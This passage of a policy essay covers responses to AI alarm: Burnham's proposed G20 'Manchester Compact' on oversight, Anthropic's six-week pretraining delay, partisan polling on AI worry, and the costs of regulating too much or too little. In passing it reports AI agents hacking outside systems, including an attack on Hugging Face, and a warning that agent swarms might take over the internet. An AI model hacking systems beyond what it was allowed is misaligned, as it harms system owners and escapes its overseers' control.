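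Britain's response owes more to the alarm. In a speech on November 30, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Coxon and Hubinger gave similar forecasts, but no incident had shown this happening. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The presidency also gave him an occasion to act, and British governments have wanted a leading role in AI diplomacy since the 2023 summit. Business Quarter reports that he would put international principles ahead of the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September, so the alarm has so far led to a proposed international agreement and delayed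 domestic legislation.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. In his September essay, however, he had given the attack on Hugging Face as one reason to slow down, and said that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He seems to mean that nothing new had gone wrong. Fear of what the next models might do, informed by what earlier ones had done, best explains the delay.

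Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. It had been a public company for eleven days, and Amodei had been urging others to slow down since September. The delay also disrupts little, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it may do more to show that a company can pause than to make anyone safer.

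### Republicans and Democrats

Before September 2026, Republicans and Democrats had not moved far apart in how worried they were about AI or in what they wanted done about it, as they would have if the alarm had polarised the public. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party in earlier years. In a Gallup survey the same year, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

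Politicians were not neatly divided by party either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The day after Trump's posts about a conspiracy, his former strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both due at the same Washington event about keeping AI in the service of humans.

According to Pew, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 2025. Republicans held the White House at the time, which probably explains much of the gap. People in both parties can want rules and still disagree about whether to trust a particular regulator.

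None of these polls can show what effect Trump's posts had, but climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming was already having effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats but only two-fifths of Republicans said so, after a decade in which politicians and commentators had made the subject a test of party loyalty. When Trump groups AI warnings with climate change, he invites his supporters to treat them the same way. Pollsters could test for this by repeating the 2025 questions, telling a random half of respondents what Trump had said, and checking whether only the Republicans in that half became less worried.

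### Too much regulation and too little

Sacks fears that companies would have to wait for approval while China moved ahead, and Huang fears that frightened businesses would put off using AI. Such delays could do a lot of harm. Suppose that AI will one day save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a rule delays this by three months. About 250,000 people would die whom AI could have saved. The rule would still be worth having if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.003 percentage points, since that would save more than 250,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive, on average. If it left the chance unchanged, the deaths would bring no benefit. Fear of nuclear power led to plant closures that caused deaths in much the same way.

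A rule needs a plausible explanation of how it would reduce the danger. The explanation is weak if the rule delays one company by six weeks and gains only two or three days. It might be plausible for an agreement that covered every leading company, but such an agreement would impose a far greater burden.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a real danger because the people describing it sound extreme. Trump went from dismissing a robot takeover to rejecting guardrails in general, and ignored the hacks that had already happened. Moderates in the AI-risk community had feared that extreme claims would lead to this kind of reaction. But Trump had resisted AI rules for years, so a calmer warning might not have persuaded him either. Some people also ignore calm warnings. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models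 began hacking outside systems.

Researchers could test whether extreme claims discredit modest ones by sending legislators' offices letters proposing a law that would make companies report hacks by their AI agents. Half the letters would mention only the hacks, and the other half would add that AI might kill everyone. If fewer offices replied to the second version, campaigners would have good reason to leave out extinction when asking for that law.

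The American government made the mistakes of publicly dismissing the danger and, at the same time, using unpublished rules and export controls to influence which models companies could release. Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice. Companies face the delays of regulation, and the public can't check whether it is any safer as a result.

The federal response has been weak, judged by the hacks alone. Someone who agrees with Huang that the chance of extinction is zero could still want companies to report every break-in by their AI agents and to face penalties for hiding one. Such a law would delay few benefits, and Congress could repeal it if the problem went away. The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how likely catastrophe is.
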